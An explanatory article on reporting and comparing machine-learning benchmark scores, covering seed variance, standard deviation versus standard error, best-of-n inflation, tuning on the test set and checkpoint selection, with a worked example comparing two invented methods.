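# Reporting and comparing benchmark results fairly: rounding, seed variance and matching published scores

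## What a results table reports

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers who propose a new method usually argue for it by running it on a shared test and printing its score in a table beside the scores of earlier methods. A higher score is their evidence that the new method is better.

The strength of the evidence in a results table depends on how the researchers chose the settings, how many times they ran the method, how much its score varies between runs, and whether the older scores were measured the same way. Tables usually leave this information out. Two careful groups with identical results can print different tables and reach different conclusions.

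### Benchmarks, splits and scores

A *benchmark* is a shared test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide it into four components: a problem (what the model has to predict), a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric that turns the model's answers into a number, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by that number. Their example is MNIST, in which the model has to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87% of the images right, so people now learn little from MNIST scores.

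Researchers usually divide the data into three sets. The model learns from the *training set*. Researchers use the *development set*, also called the validation set, which is labelled data, to compare versions of the method and choose *hyperparameters*, the settings fixed before training starts. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. Someone might try 0.01, find it too high and lower it to 0.003. The *test set* is only for the final score. Evaluators who adjust prompts or other settings should do so on separate data from those used for the reported result, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

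For questions with a right answer the usual metric is *accuracy*, the share of answers that are correct. A model with 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%. In symbols, let $c_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. On a test set of $N$ questions,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i .$$

With 1,000 questions each answer is worth 0.1 percentage points, and no single run can score anything between 71.3% and 71.4%.

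A percentage in a results table can stand for two different quantities. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the particular questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the larger population of similar questions. Most papers report one figure without specifying which they mean. Readers who want to know how the model will do on new questions need generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain because the test set is only one sample of the questions that could have been written.

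Earlier methods in the table are called *baselines*. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) records a definition of *state of the art* as the model with the most favourable score on a benchmark's metric for a task. The term means first place on one dataset on one date, not a judgement on a whole field. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that the justification for a new algorithm now largely depends on beating the state of the art.

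### How printed scores became the yardstick

The practice of comparing results with other people's owes much to speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter likening speech researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" whose projects produced no sure knowledge. The letter did great damage to speech research in the United States. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech work after 1972, describes how Jelinek's group found a way out by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test material with a metric calculated by computer, which left little room for showmanship.

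Charles Wayne used the idea in a speech programme he started in 1986 at DARPA, the US defence research agency. All participating groups shared the same data and metric. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Liberman says the method lasted because it gave newcomers a well-defined task and gave funders proof of gradual progress during decades without a breakthrough product. Machine learning followed a similar path. Splitting data into training and test parts was already old practice. The new step, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), was reusing the same datasets as benchmarks. This became easy once David Aha, then a graduate student, opened a repository where anyone could download them.

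Once everybody measures on the same questions with the same metric, nobody has to rebuild a rival's system in order to compare with it, because the rival's paper already contains the number. This saves a great deal of work, and it is still common. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 randomly sampled technical reports on open-weight language models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. In 8, the developers had rerun the rival models under one setup. (Language models did the coding and a script checked their quotations, so the exact counts may be off by a little.)

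A copied score keeps its meaning only if the test conditions stay the same. DARPA's programme supplied all its groups with the same metric and material, but two papers written years apart may share only the benchmark's name. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a test in which researchers retrained the main image-recognition designs on ImageNot, a dataset they had built to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. The designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. Rankings therefore tend to carry over better than raw scores, which is a problem for a table that combines raw scores from several sources.

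### Method A, method B and the seed

This example compares two invented methods on a test set of 1,000 questions. An earlier paper reports 71.3% accuracy for method A, from one run, with no indication of spread. Method B is new, and its developers have trained it five times.

| Method | Runs | Accuracy of each run (%) | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (published) | 1 | 71.3 | 713 |
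| B (new) | 5 | 71.2, 72.9, 71.8, 72.6, 71.5 | 712, 729, 718, 726, 715 |

A *run* is one complete execution that yields one score. It usually covers training and evaluation, but may cover only evaluation if the model is already trained. B's five runs used the same data, code and hyperparameters, and differed only in the *seed*, the number that initializes the random-number generator.

Training a neural network uses random numbers to set the initial weights, to order the training examples and often to choose which parts of the network to switch off at each step. The seed determines these numbers, so changing it produces a different trained network. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat, but Reimers and Gurevych (2017) point out in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* that there is no justification for choosing one seed over another.

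A finished model's score can also vary between evaluation runs. Language models often choose their words partly at random, and the International Network warns evaluators that outputs differ between attempts even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove the randomness, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. This variation is distinct from the variation between training seeds, and a study can have both. *DASH* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, averages each trained model's results over 12 attempts at every problem and repeats the training with four seeds.

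### Mean, standard deviation, standard error

Five scores are awkward to print, so papers summarise them. For $n$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the *mean* is their sum divided by $n$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

B's scores add up to 360.0, which makes the mean 72.0.

The *standard deviation* (SD) is the typical distance of a single run from the mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

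B's runs lie −0.8, +0.9, −0.2, +0.6 and −0.5 points from their mean of 72.0. The squares of those distances add up to 2.10. Dividing by 4 gives 0.525, and the square root of that is the SD, 0.72 points. The divisor is $n-1$ because the scores as a group lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, and the smaller divisor compensates. Dividing by 5 would have given 0.65, a noticeable difference with so few runs. An SD of 0.72 is not unusual. In *DASH*, the SDs over four seeds ranged from 0.30 to 1.30 points, depending on the benchmark and model size.

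The *standard error* (SE) of the mean is the uncertainty of the mean itself. For independent runs,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which for B is 0.72 / √5, or 0.32 points. If B's developers trained it twenty times instead of five, the SD would stay somewhere near 0.7, since retraining does not make the method any steadier, while the SE would fall to about 0.16. People confuse the two constantly. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* ranks the mix-up among the most common data-entry errors in pooled medical studies, and *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* has a typical case, a study of lupus patients that gave their mean age as 42.6 years with an SE of 2 and left readers with no idea how widely the ages ranged.

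The same formula works on questions as well as on runs. Each question scores 1 or 0, and when 72% of them score 1, the SD of those values is √(0.72 × 0.28), about 0.45. Dividing by √1,000 gives a question-sampling error of 0.014, or 1.4 points. B's SE of 0.32 includes none of this error, because all five runs used the same 1,000 questions. In this example, the questions are the larger source of uncertainty about how B would do on new ones, but the reverse can also happen. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points for its 1,000-item benchmark and even larger variation between training seeds.

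### Three headlines from the same runs

B's developers could report a gain of 1.6 points over A by comparing B's best seed, 72.9, with A's 71.3. Both scores are accurate, but B's is the best of five runs and A's comes from a single run. The best of five tends to beat a single run even when the methods are equally good. Anyone who trains B again should expect about 72.0.

They could write "+0.7 points", the difference between B's mean and A's published score. This is the best single estimate of the gain from these numbers, and it means seven more correct answers in a thousand.

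They could also write "no clear difference". One of B's own runs, at 71.2, falls below A. The 0.7 gap is about the size of B's SD, the typical distance between a single run and B's mean. And A's 71.3 comes from a single run. If A's runs vary about as much as B's, A's true mean could easily be anywhere from 70.6 to 72.0, and the real gain anywhere from 0 to 1.4 points. The "+0.7" headline is compatible with this, but it gives the estimate without showing how weak the evidence for it is.

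Reimers and Gurevych reran two published programs for named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in text, changing only the random seed. They compared the programs on F1, a metric that combines how many of a system's labels are right with how many of the true labels it finds. Ma and Hovy had published a score of 91.21% for their system and concluded that it was a significant improvement on the system by Lample and colleagues, which had a published score of 90.94%. In the reruns, the median for Ma and Hovy's system was 90.64% over 86 seeds, and the median for Lample and colleagues' was 90.81% over 41 seeds, so the order reversed. The best of the 86 reruns of Ma and Hovy's system scored 91.00%, below the published 91.21%.

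*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives the reason for rerunning a recipe with different seeds. Its researchers had been ranking training recipes on one run each, assuming without checking that a second run would return the same score. The paper describes the spread across seeds as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all", and any claimed effect has to be distinguishable from that spread.

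Researchers still rely on single runs mainly because each extra run at full scale costs another training budget. Only 4 of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample state more than one training run or give a spread, and none of the 26 from 2024 onward does. *GLOBE* (2025) presents a fast approximation method for physics simulations. Its team could not afford error bars across one whole benchmark, so they printed single-run scores to match the earlier literature, labelled them as such and drew no conclusions from small differences. The *DASH* team ran four seeds but declined to claim statistical significance against baselines taken from a single run or from someone else's paper. B's developers are in the same position when they compare it with A.

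An author makes several choices between the raw runs and the headline number, and each can change how A and B compare. The first is which settings and seed to report, and what data to use in choosing them. The second is the number of runs. If B's developers had stopped after one, they would have reported a loss of 0.1 or a gain of 1.6, 0.5, 1.3 or 0.2, depending on the seed. The author also chooses how to describe the spread. Both "72.0 ± 0.72" and "72.0 ± 0.32" are correct for these five runs, but the first gives the SD and the second the SE. Rounding matters too, since a table in whole points would show 71 against 72 and turn a gain of 0.7 into a gain of 1. Evaluation conditions also need to match, because a different prompt or answer-extraction rule in A's original evaluation could account for the seven-question difference even if B is no better. Finally, the statistical tests an author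 can run depend on whether A's answers to the individual questions still exist or only the 71.3.

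## Choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints and seeds without the test set

Before training the five runs in the table, the developers had to choose B's learning rate, size and training length. Teams usually try several values and keep the one that scores best. If B's developers compared the values using the 1,000 test questions, part of the 72.0% comes from settings that happen to suit those questions, and that part won't carry over to new ones.

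### The procedure and the budget

In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) tells researchers to set the test examples aside at the start and use them only once, because reusing them biases the estimate of how a model will perform on unseen data.

1. Split the labelled data into training, development and test sets, or take over the benchmark's official split.
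2. Fix the search space (which hyperparameters to vary, and over what range) and the budget (how many configurations to try). A *configuration* is one complete choice of hyperparameters.
3. Train each configuration on the training set, score it on the development set and keep the best.
4. Score the winner on the test set once. With several seeds, train the winning configuration with each of them and print the mean.
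5. Give every baseline the same treatment and the same budget.

For example, *One Distribution, Two Channels* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory a language model needs for long texts, set aside 320 development examples and allowed each method at most ten configurations. Each baseline's candidates included its published best settings and nearby values. The paper tuned on one model at one compression level, then kept those settings for all the other models and benchmarks.

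Some benchmarks come without a development set. *Neural Morphological Tagging for Nguni Languages* (2025), which labels the parts of words in isiZulu and related languages, had only training and test data, so it held out 10% of the training data for tuning. After choosing the settings, it retrained on all the training data and averaged the test results of five seeds. This requires some extra training but uses no test data for tuning.

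A paper should report its hyperparameter tuning budget because the best-scoring method can depend on it. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019) tuned two text classifiers on the same sentiment task, trying 50 random configurations of each. For budgets of up to about ten configurations, logistic regression (a simple statistical model) had the higher expected development score. For larger budgets, a neural network did.

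Readers can rarely check for this. In fifty papers sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, the same researchers found that 74% gave at least some of the winning hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% the ranges searched. To estimate the size of one unreported search, they tuned BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model. They needed about 55 configurations and 18 GPU-days before the best one could be expected to match the published score. The original paper mentioned no such search.

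A comparison can be unfair even when each method is tuned with the same number of configurations. In the sentiment experiment, training the logistic regression once took about 1.6 seconds on a CPU, while training the neural network once took 39 seconds on a GPU. People also know better where to look for good settings of a familiar method than of a new one. *Show Your Work* gives a rule for unequal budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, the result stands because more tuning could only have helped it, but if the other method wins, nobody can tell whether the method or the tuning made the difference.

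### Why the best of several scores is too high

A score depends partly on the quality of the method and partly on luck. Picking the highest of several scores selects for both, so the winning score tends to be higher than the winner would get again, even if each score is unbiased. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) notes that an algorithm whose best hyperparameter setting seems to beat a baseline will therefore tend to do worse than expected in later evaluations.

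For scores that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the size of the effect depends only on $\sigma$ and the number of runs $n$:

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + k_n\,\sigma .$$

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) gives $k_5 \approx 1.163$ and $k_{10} \approx 1.539$. B has a mean of 72.0 and an SD of 0.72, so its best run out of five should score about 72.0 + 1.163 × 0.72 = 72.8. The best run in the table scored 72.9, so luck alone could explain it. With ten runs, the expected best score would be about 73.1, without any improvement to B.

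The same arithmetic applies to A. If its 71.3 was the best of five runs with a similar spread, A's mean is nearer 70.5, and B's real lead is about 1.5 points instead of 0.7. The published table doesn't show whether it was. Bajgar and colleagues looked at more than ten papers on one reading-comprehension benchmark and found that most reported the best single model's result without the number of models trained.

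Normality is a convenient assumption, and the scores of different configurations often break it. *Show Your Work* contains a formula that does without it. Suppose a team has tried $m$ random configurations and sorted their development scores from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(m)}$. The estimated best score for a team that tries only $n$ of them is

$$\hat{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{m}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{m}\right)^{n}\right].$$

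The bracket is the probability that the $i$-th score is the highest of $n$ scores drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed. It equals the probability that all $n$ scores lie at or below the $i$-th score, which is $(i/m)^n$, minus the probability that they all lie below it.

The formula works on any set of independent scores, so we can apply it to B's five as a small example, with $n = 2$. The weights are then 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25.

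| Score (sorted) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 71.2 | 0.04 | 2.848 |
| 71.5 | 0.12 | 8.580 |
| 71.8 | 0.20 | 14.360 |
| 72.6 | 0.28 | 20.328 |
| 72.9 | 0.36 | 26.244 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 72.36 |

A team that trained B twice and kept the better run should expect about 72.4. The formula gives the plain mean, 72.0, for $n = 1$ and 72.7 for $n = 5$. A team can plot the estimate against $n$, using scores it already has, to see how much each extra configuration raises the expected score.

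The estimate runs slightly low because drawing with repeats wastes some of the draws. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and proposed a version that draws without repeats, which gives 72.45 for the case above. They also warned against attaching bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from resampling the same scores many times. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it about 70% of the time once $n$ reached 20. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), who had proposed the original formula, responded with their own simulations in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They agreed that the newer version has no bias, but found that it varies more from sample to sample and more often ranks the worse of two models higher. They recommend the original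 formula. The choice hardly matters for a curve in an appendix, but a paper should use the same formula for every method.

### When the development set is a poor guide

Both formulas describe the best score on the data used for selection. If a team selects on the development set and reports the winner's test score, the inflation should affect only the development score. However, the development set may still fail to identify a better model.

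Boo(n), short for expected best-out-of-$n$ performance, takes this into account. Bajgar and colleagues proposed it for people who train several copies of a model and put the best into use, and who therefore care more about a good copy than a typical one. The estimate uses the same weights as above, but sorts the runs by development score and averages their *test* scores. For normally distributed scores it becomes

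$$\text{Boo}_n = \mu_{\text{test}} + \rho\,\sigma_{\text{test}}\,k_n ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between development and test scores. If $\rho$ is zero, choosing by development score gains nothing over choosing at random.

When only the seed changes, the correlation $\rho$ between development and test accuracy can be very small. Bajgar and colleagues trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times this way, and found correlations of 0.10 and 0.18, respectively. When they varied the reading model's hyperparameters at random, the correlation rose to 0.83, and choosing the run with the best development score raised expected test accuracy from 61.3% with one training run to 63.3% with five.

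With a correlation of 0.10, the seed of B that does best in development has an expected test score of 72.0 + 0.10 × 0.72 × 1.163, or about 72.1. With a correlation of 0.83, the expected score is about 72.7. These are approximations because the measured figures are rank correlations. Development-set noise is smaller than the difference between good and bad learning rates but usually larger than the difference between two seeds of one recipe, so it makes sense to choose hyperparameters on the development set and average over seeds. Selecting a seed on development data is acceptable, but a team should not expect it to raise the test score much.

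Hyperparameter search can also overtune, ending on a configuration that scores better on development data but worse on new data than one it found earlier. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed several large public collections of tuning runs with both development and test scores. In about 60% of the runs, the final choice did at least as well on new data as every configuration that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the first configuration tried. These shares cover only runs in which tuning could noticeably improve the test score, and they vary widely by collection. One collection showed almost no losses from overtuning, while two others showed severe losses in more than 15% of runs. Overtuning is mainly a concern for small datasets.

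On small datasets, the winner's own development score is an especially unreliable result to report. *EasyClassifier* (2026) presents a tool for researchers who do not program and tests it by letting it choose among seven standard classifiers on half of each dataset, with the other half kept to measure actual accuracy. Common practice is to report the winner's score from *cross-validation*, where each part of the data, or fold, takes a turn as the held-out part. On a medical dataset of 183 rows, this overstated the accuracy by 9.9 points. The tool's own estimate overstated it by 2.5 points. It repeats the choice of classifier inside each fold, so the choice never uses the rows used for scoring. Common practice also leaked information from the held-out rows during data preparation, but most of the excess came from reporting the winner's own score.

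### How much tuning on the test set inflates a score

Textbooks strongly warn against tuning on the test set, but few people had measured how much harm it does. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured this with 36,000 trained models, using eight model architectures on each of five classification benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a small synthetic relative of the handwritten-digit task, and CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs. The other three are language tasks from the GLUE collection: RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?).

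For each architecture they made 30 paired runs. In each run they drew a fresh split into training, development and test sets, trained a model with each of 30 random configurations (seed included), and scored every model on both the development and the test set. They then picked the model with the best development score and the model with the best test score, and compared the test accuracy of the two. Because both picks came from the same 30 models, the difference is the inflation caused by selecting on the test set.

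| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Mean inflation (points) | Range over 8 architectures | Overtake a rival if they alone tune on the test set | Change rank upwards if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | about 740 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,000 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | about 510 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
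| CoLA | about 1,760 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Inflation appears on every benchmark, but for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark it is smaller than the SD between runs. It shrinks as the test set grows, as one would expect if tuning exploits chance features of the questions. In these figures it is between half and all of the question-sampling error. If that proportion held in the running example, where the error is 1.4 points, tuning on the test set would add roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points to B's score, and B leads A by only 0.7.

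Choosing models on the test set did not improve their accuracy on new data. The researchers scored the CIFAR-10 models chosen each way on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images that other researchers had collected to match the original. Models chosen on the development set averaged 86.16%, and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%.

The last two columns of the table show how tuning on the test set affects rankings. If one model is tuned on the test set while its rivals are tuned on development data, 18 of the 40 models overtake at least one rival they would otherwise trail. On RTE, for instance, BERT-base moves from fifth place to third. If every model is tuned on the test set, all of the scores rise by similar amounts and only 2 of the 40 models move up, each by one place. Raschka had already used invented numbers to show that a bias shared equally by all models doesn't change their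 ranking: three models at 75%, 70% and 65% keep their order if an evaluation lowers each score by ten points.

Rankings with wide gaps are therefore fairly safe, but typical claims of progress are less so. Both swaps were between models with close scores. The gap was 0.30 points on MRPC, where the ordinary spread between runs was 1.34, and 0.14 on CoLA, where the spread was 0.88. On CIFAR-10, most of the architectures were so far apart that an inflation of 0.1 could hardly reorder them. New methods often lead by margins closer to those of the swapped pairs.

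There are other reasons not to treat the study as permission to select on the test set. The researchers used random search, in which no configuration depends on earlier results. A person or automatic optimizer that adjusts settings after seeing each test score can fit the test set more closely. Every model in the study also had the same budget of 30 configurations, whereas real teams' budgets differ. All the tasks were small classification tasks. Fregonara and colleagues do not want to make the practice normal, and they ask people who do it to say so.

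### Benchmarks whose development set is the test set

For years, much of the field has tuned on the same data it reports results on for two of the best-known benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. The organizers of both withheld the official test labels, and researchers began reporting results on the labelled development split instead. Unless a team held back some training data, it then had only that split to tune on.

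Fregonara and colleagues traced the habit of choosing models by their development-set scores through published code. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a standard programming library, scores the model on the development split after each pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The code for several prominent image models labels that split "test". BERT, which introduced an influential language model in 2018, searched for the settings that did best on the GLUE development set. For the smaller tasks, it also restarted training several times and kept the best attempt. Its successor, RoBERTa, kept whichever saved version scored highest on the split it then reported.

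A newcomer to these benchmarks needs to know how the older scores were produced before putting them in a table. If the published baselines all tuned on the reported split, a new method that did the same, with a similar number of attempts, can fairly be compared with them. The ranking will be meaningful even though every score is too high. Fregonara and colleagues consider this the practical option for authors who must compare with such work, provided they openly state that they tuned this way.

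A new method tuned on held-out training data is at a disadvantage against baselines tuned on the test set, so a win is more convincing. If it loses by a point on a test set of a thousand questions, the selection rule alone could explain the loss. The best remedy is to report a second score for the new method, selected the same way as the baseline scores and labelled as such. The reverse comparison, with only the new method tuned on the test set, let 18 of 40 models overtake a rival.

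Selecting results by the same rules does not make a comparison fair if one team tries more runs than another. The best of a hundred restarts beats the best of five on average, whatever data the team used to choose it. *Show Your Work* mentions follow-up work to BERT that reported the best of twenty or of a hundred random initializations. The number of initializations was at least disclosed, so readers could allow for it.

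### Checkpoints in language-model training

In current language-model work, the most common selection is among *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. During *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or reason, a single run may produce ten or thirty checkpoints with noticeably different scores.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a team can gain by choosing among a run's checkpoints. They studied 75 runs in which a model learned from worked examples, mostly of mathematics. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints were 3.5 points apart. They split the evaluation questions in half at random, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves.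 The picked checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for picking but 0.05 points better on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from reusing the questions.

Choosing checkpoints on proper development data did not clearly help either. Across 81 runs, checkpoints chosen by accuracy on roughly 300 separate questions did as well as the final checkpoint, to within a few tenths of a point. Checkpoints chosen by *validation loss*, which is lower when the model gives the correct answers higher probability, did 0.76 points worse than the final checkpoint. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a similar problem in training models to carry out tasks over many steps. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, while the best task performance on development questions always came on the third pass or later.

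Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers, may be different. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) made 12 comparisons on each of three training sets, and the final checkpoint was best in only two or three of each 12. This leaves more room for a selection rule, whether good or unfair, to raise the score. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) noted that most papers in its area leave the rule unspecified, and scored its 24 trained variants under several rules. Picking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark gave scores about 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than using a fixed training length. The baselines gained slightly more from this than the new method did, so the paper could show that the method's lead did not depend on the rule.

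A table is harder to interpret when it mixes rules for choosing checkpoints. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) states that it reports two of the methods at the checkpoint that did best on the evaluation benchmarks themselves, and the other trained methods at step 200. With only 150 evaluation questions, this could give those two methods a considerable advantage, though a method that beats them from a fixed step does so despite that advantage.

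*AIPO* (2026), which introduces a reinforcement-learning method, held out part of the training data, scored every method on it every ten steps, and applied the same selection rule to its own method and all the reinforcement-learning baselines. *PragReST* (2026) built a selection set that shares no items with any of its four test benchmarks, and graded every checkpoint of a given model on the same questions. A team with no spare questions can do what *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did with its 100 evaluation prompts. It split the prompts in half 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The scores on the unused halves matched the reported scores, which is direct evidence that choosing on the evaluation prompts had not inflated them. In one of seven settings, the paper reported a different checkpoint from the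 one this procedure favoured, and explained why.

These precautions don't cover the many informal decisions that developers make while watching the same benchmarks for months, so makers of open language models have begun to keep whole benchmarks out of development. *Tulu 3* (2024) developed its post-training recipe on one suite and tested it on another that it had not used for decisions. Most of its choices carried over, but in mathematics the trends on the two suites differed, and it concluded that it had overfitted somewhat to MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *Olmo 3* (2025) likewise kept four benchmarks out of its development suite, one for each broad ability it targeted.

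## What to vary between runs, and how many runs to do

B's five runs differed only in seed, so their SD of 0.72 points measures only variation from the random choices the seed controls. Different training examples, another hyperparameter search or a different set of a thousand questions would also have changed the score, but the five runs don't show by how much.

### What "three seeds" covers

A "mean of three seeds" can come from training a model three times or from evaluating a single trained or downloaded model three times. These two experiments cover different sources of variation.

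| Source of variation | What changes | Three training seeds | Three evaluations of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | initial weights, and which parts of the network are off at each step | cover it | miss it |
| Data order | the order in which the model sees the training examples | cover it, if the seed also sets the shuffling | miss it |
| Data split | which labelled examples go into which set | miss it | miss it |
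| Hyperparameter search | the settings on which the search ends | miss it | miss it |
| Evaluation run | the model's word choices and, for agents, what their tools return | mix it in | cover it |
| Question sampling | which questions the test contains | miss it | miss it |

"Mix it in" usually means evaluating each trained model once. If the model's answers are partly random, the spread between the three scores combines training-seed and evaluation-run variation, with no way to separate them afterwards.

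The two experiments can give very different SDs, as two papers from 2026 show. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which taught language models to reason in Greek, trained one configuration with three seeds and found an SD of 4.4 points. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models interpret footage from traffic and warehouse cameras, used three seeds to evaluate one finished model three times and found an SD below 0.5 points on all five tasks checked. Both experiments are legitimate, but a paper needs to say which one it ran. Half a line is enough, such as "three training seeds, each model evaluated once".

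### Training again with another seed

Reimers and Gurevych, whose reruns reversed the published order of two named-entity systems, also trained 1,830 random configurations of a text-labelling network, spread over five tasks, twice each with different seeds. On named-entity recognition, the median difference between the two copies was 0.38 F1 points, larger than the 0.27-point lead that Ma and Hovy had published over Lample and colleagues. One pair in twenty differed by more than 1.08 points. In the most extreme pair, from a related task, the same configuration scored 82.5% with one seed and 74.3% with the other.

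Two runs of a configuration that differ only in seed show that the seed matters but give little information about the shape of the score distribution. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds each. The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with an SD of 0.23 points. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points, which Picard describes as large enough to support a publication at a selective conference.

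The 1.82-point range depends on how many seeds were tried because, unlike an SD, a range grows with the number of runs. The highest and lowest of 10,000 scores from a normal distribution should lie about 7.7 SDs apart, which here is 1.8 points. The observed range is therefore about what chance predicts, and a team that tries five seeds will see a far smaller one. Picard's stronger worry is that researchers search for seeds without meaning to. Someone who adjusts a model dozens of times before publication also draws dozens of sets of random numbers and keeps the versions that look good.

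Doubling the training time raised the mean over 500 seeds to 90.70%, but the SD was still 0.20, and the spread stopped narrowing once accuracy levelled off. Picard also trained three models on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The SD was about 0.1, and the gap between the best and worst seeds was about 0.5 points. These figures are probably too low for ImageNet in general, since every run started from the same pretrained weights and the seed affected only the last layer and the order of the images.

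Fixing the seed lets other people reproduce a particular run, but it removes none of this variation. Giving A and B the same seed doesn't make them equally lucky either, because different networks use the same random numbers for different things.

### Varying several sources at once

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of variance on five tasks: image recognition, image segmentation, two language tasks and a prediction problem from immunology. For each source, they did 200 training runs that varied only that source. They did another 200 with every seed fixed to measure the remaining numerical noise. For hyperparameters, they ran 20 searches of 200 trials each with every search method.

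Data sampling caused the most variance. In this study, that meant drawing a new training set from the available data and testing on the remaining examples, so both sets changed together. Weight initialization generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as data order. On average, repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as initialization with any of three common search methods. On the three classification tasks, the question-sampling formula, √(p(1−p)/N), predicted the effect of data sampling well, which suggests that most of it came from the limited number of test examples.

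The usual practice of varying only the initialization therefore leaves out the largest source. It also makes the mean less reliable than the number of runs suggests. Runs that share a data split and a set of hyperparameters also share whatever is peculiar about them, so their scores are correlated. If a single run has variance $V$ and the average correlation between runs is $\rho$, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is

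$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V .$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, while the second approaches $\rho V$. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of a thousand runs has a variance of about $V/2$, the same as the mean of two independent runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared several ways of averaging up to 100 runs with an ideal procedure, in which each run gets its own data split, random choices and hyperparameter search. Even on the most favourable of the five tasks, varying only the initialization was never better than two ideal runs, however many times they repeated it. Varying only the data splits was equivalent to between 2 and 10 ideal runs, depending on the task, and varying everything except the hyperparameter search was equivalent to between 2 and 100.

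The paper's main result is that this last procedure comes closer to the ideal with a fifty-first of the compute. A hundred ideal runs took 1,070 hours, and a hundred runs that reused a single hyperparameter search took 21. The saving comes entirely from reusing the search. Varying everything else as well takes no more compute than the common practice of varying only the initialization, since the number of trainings is the same.

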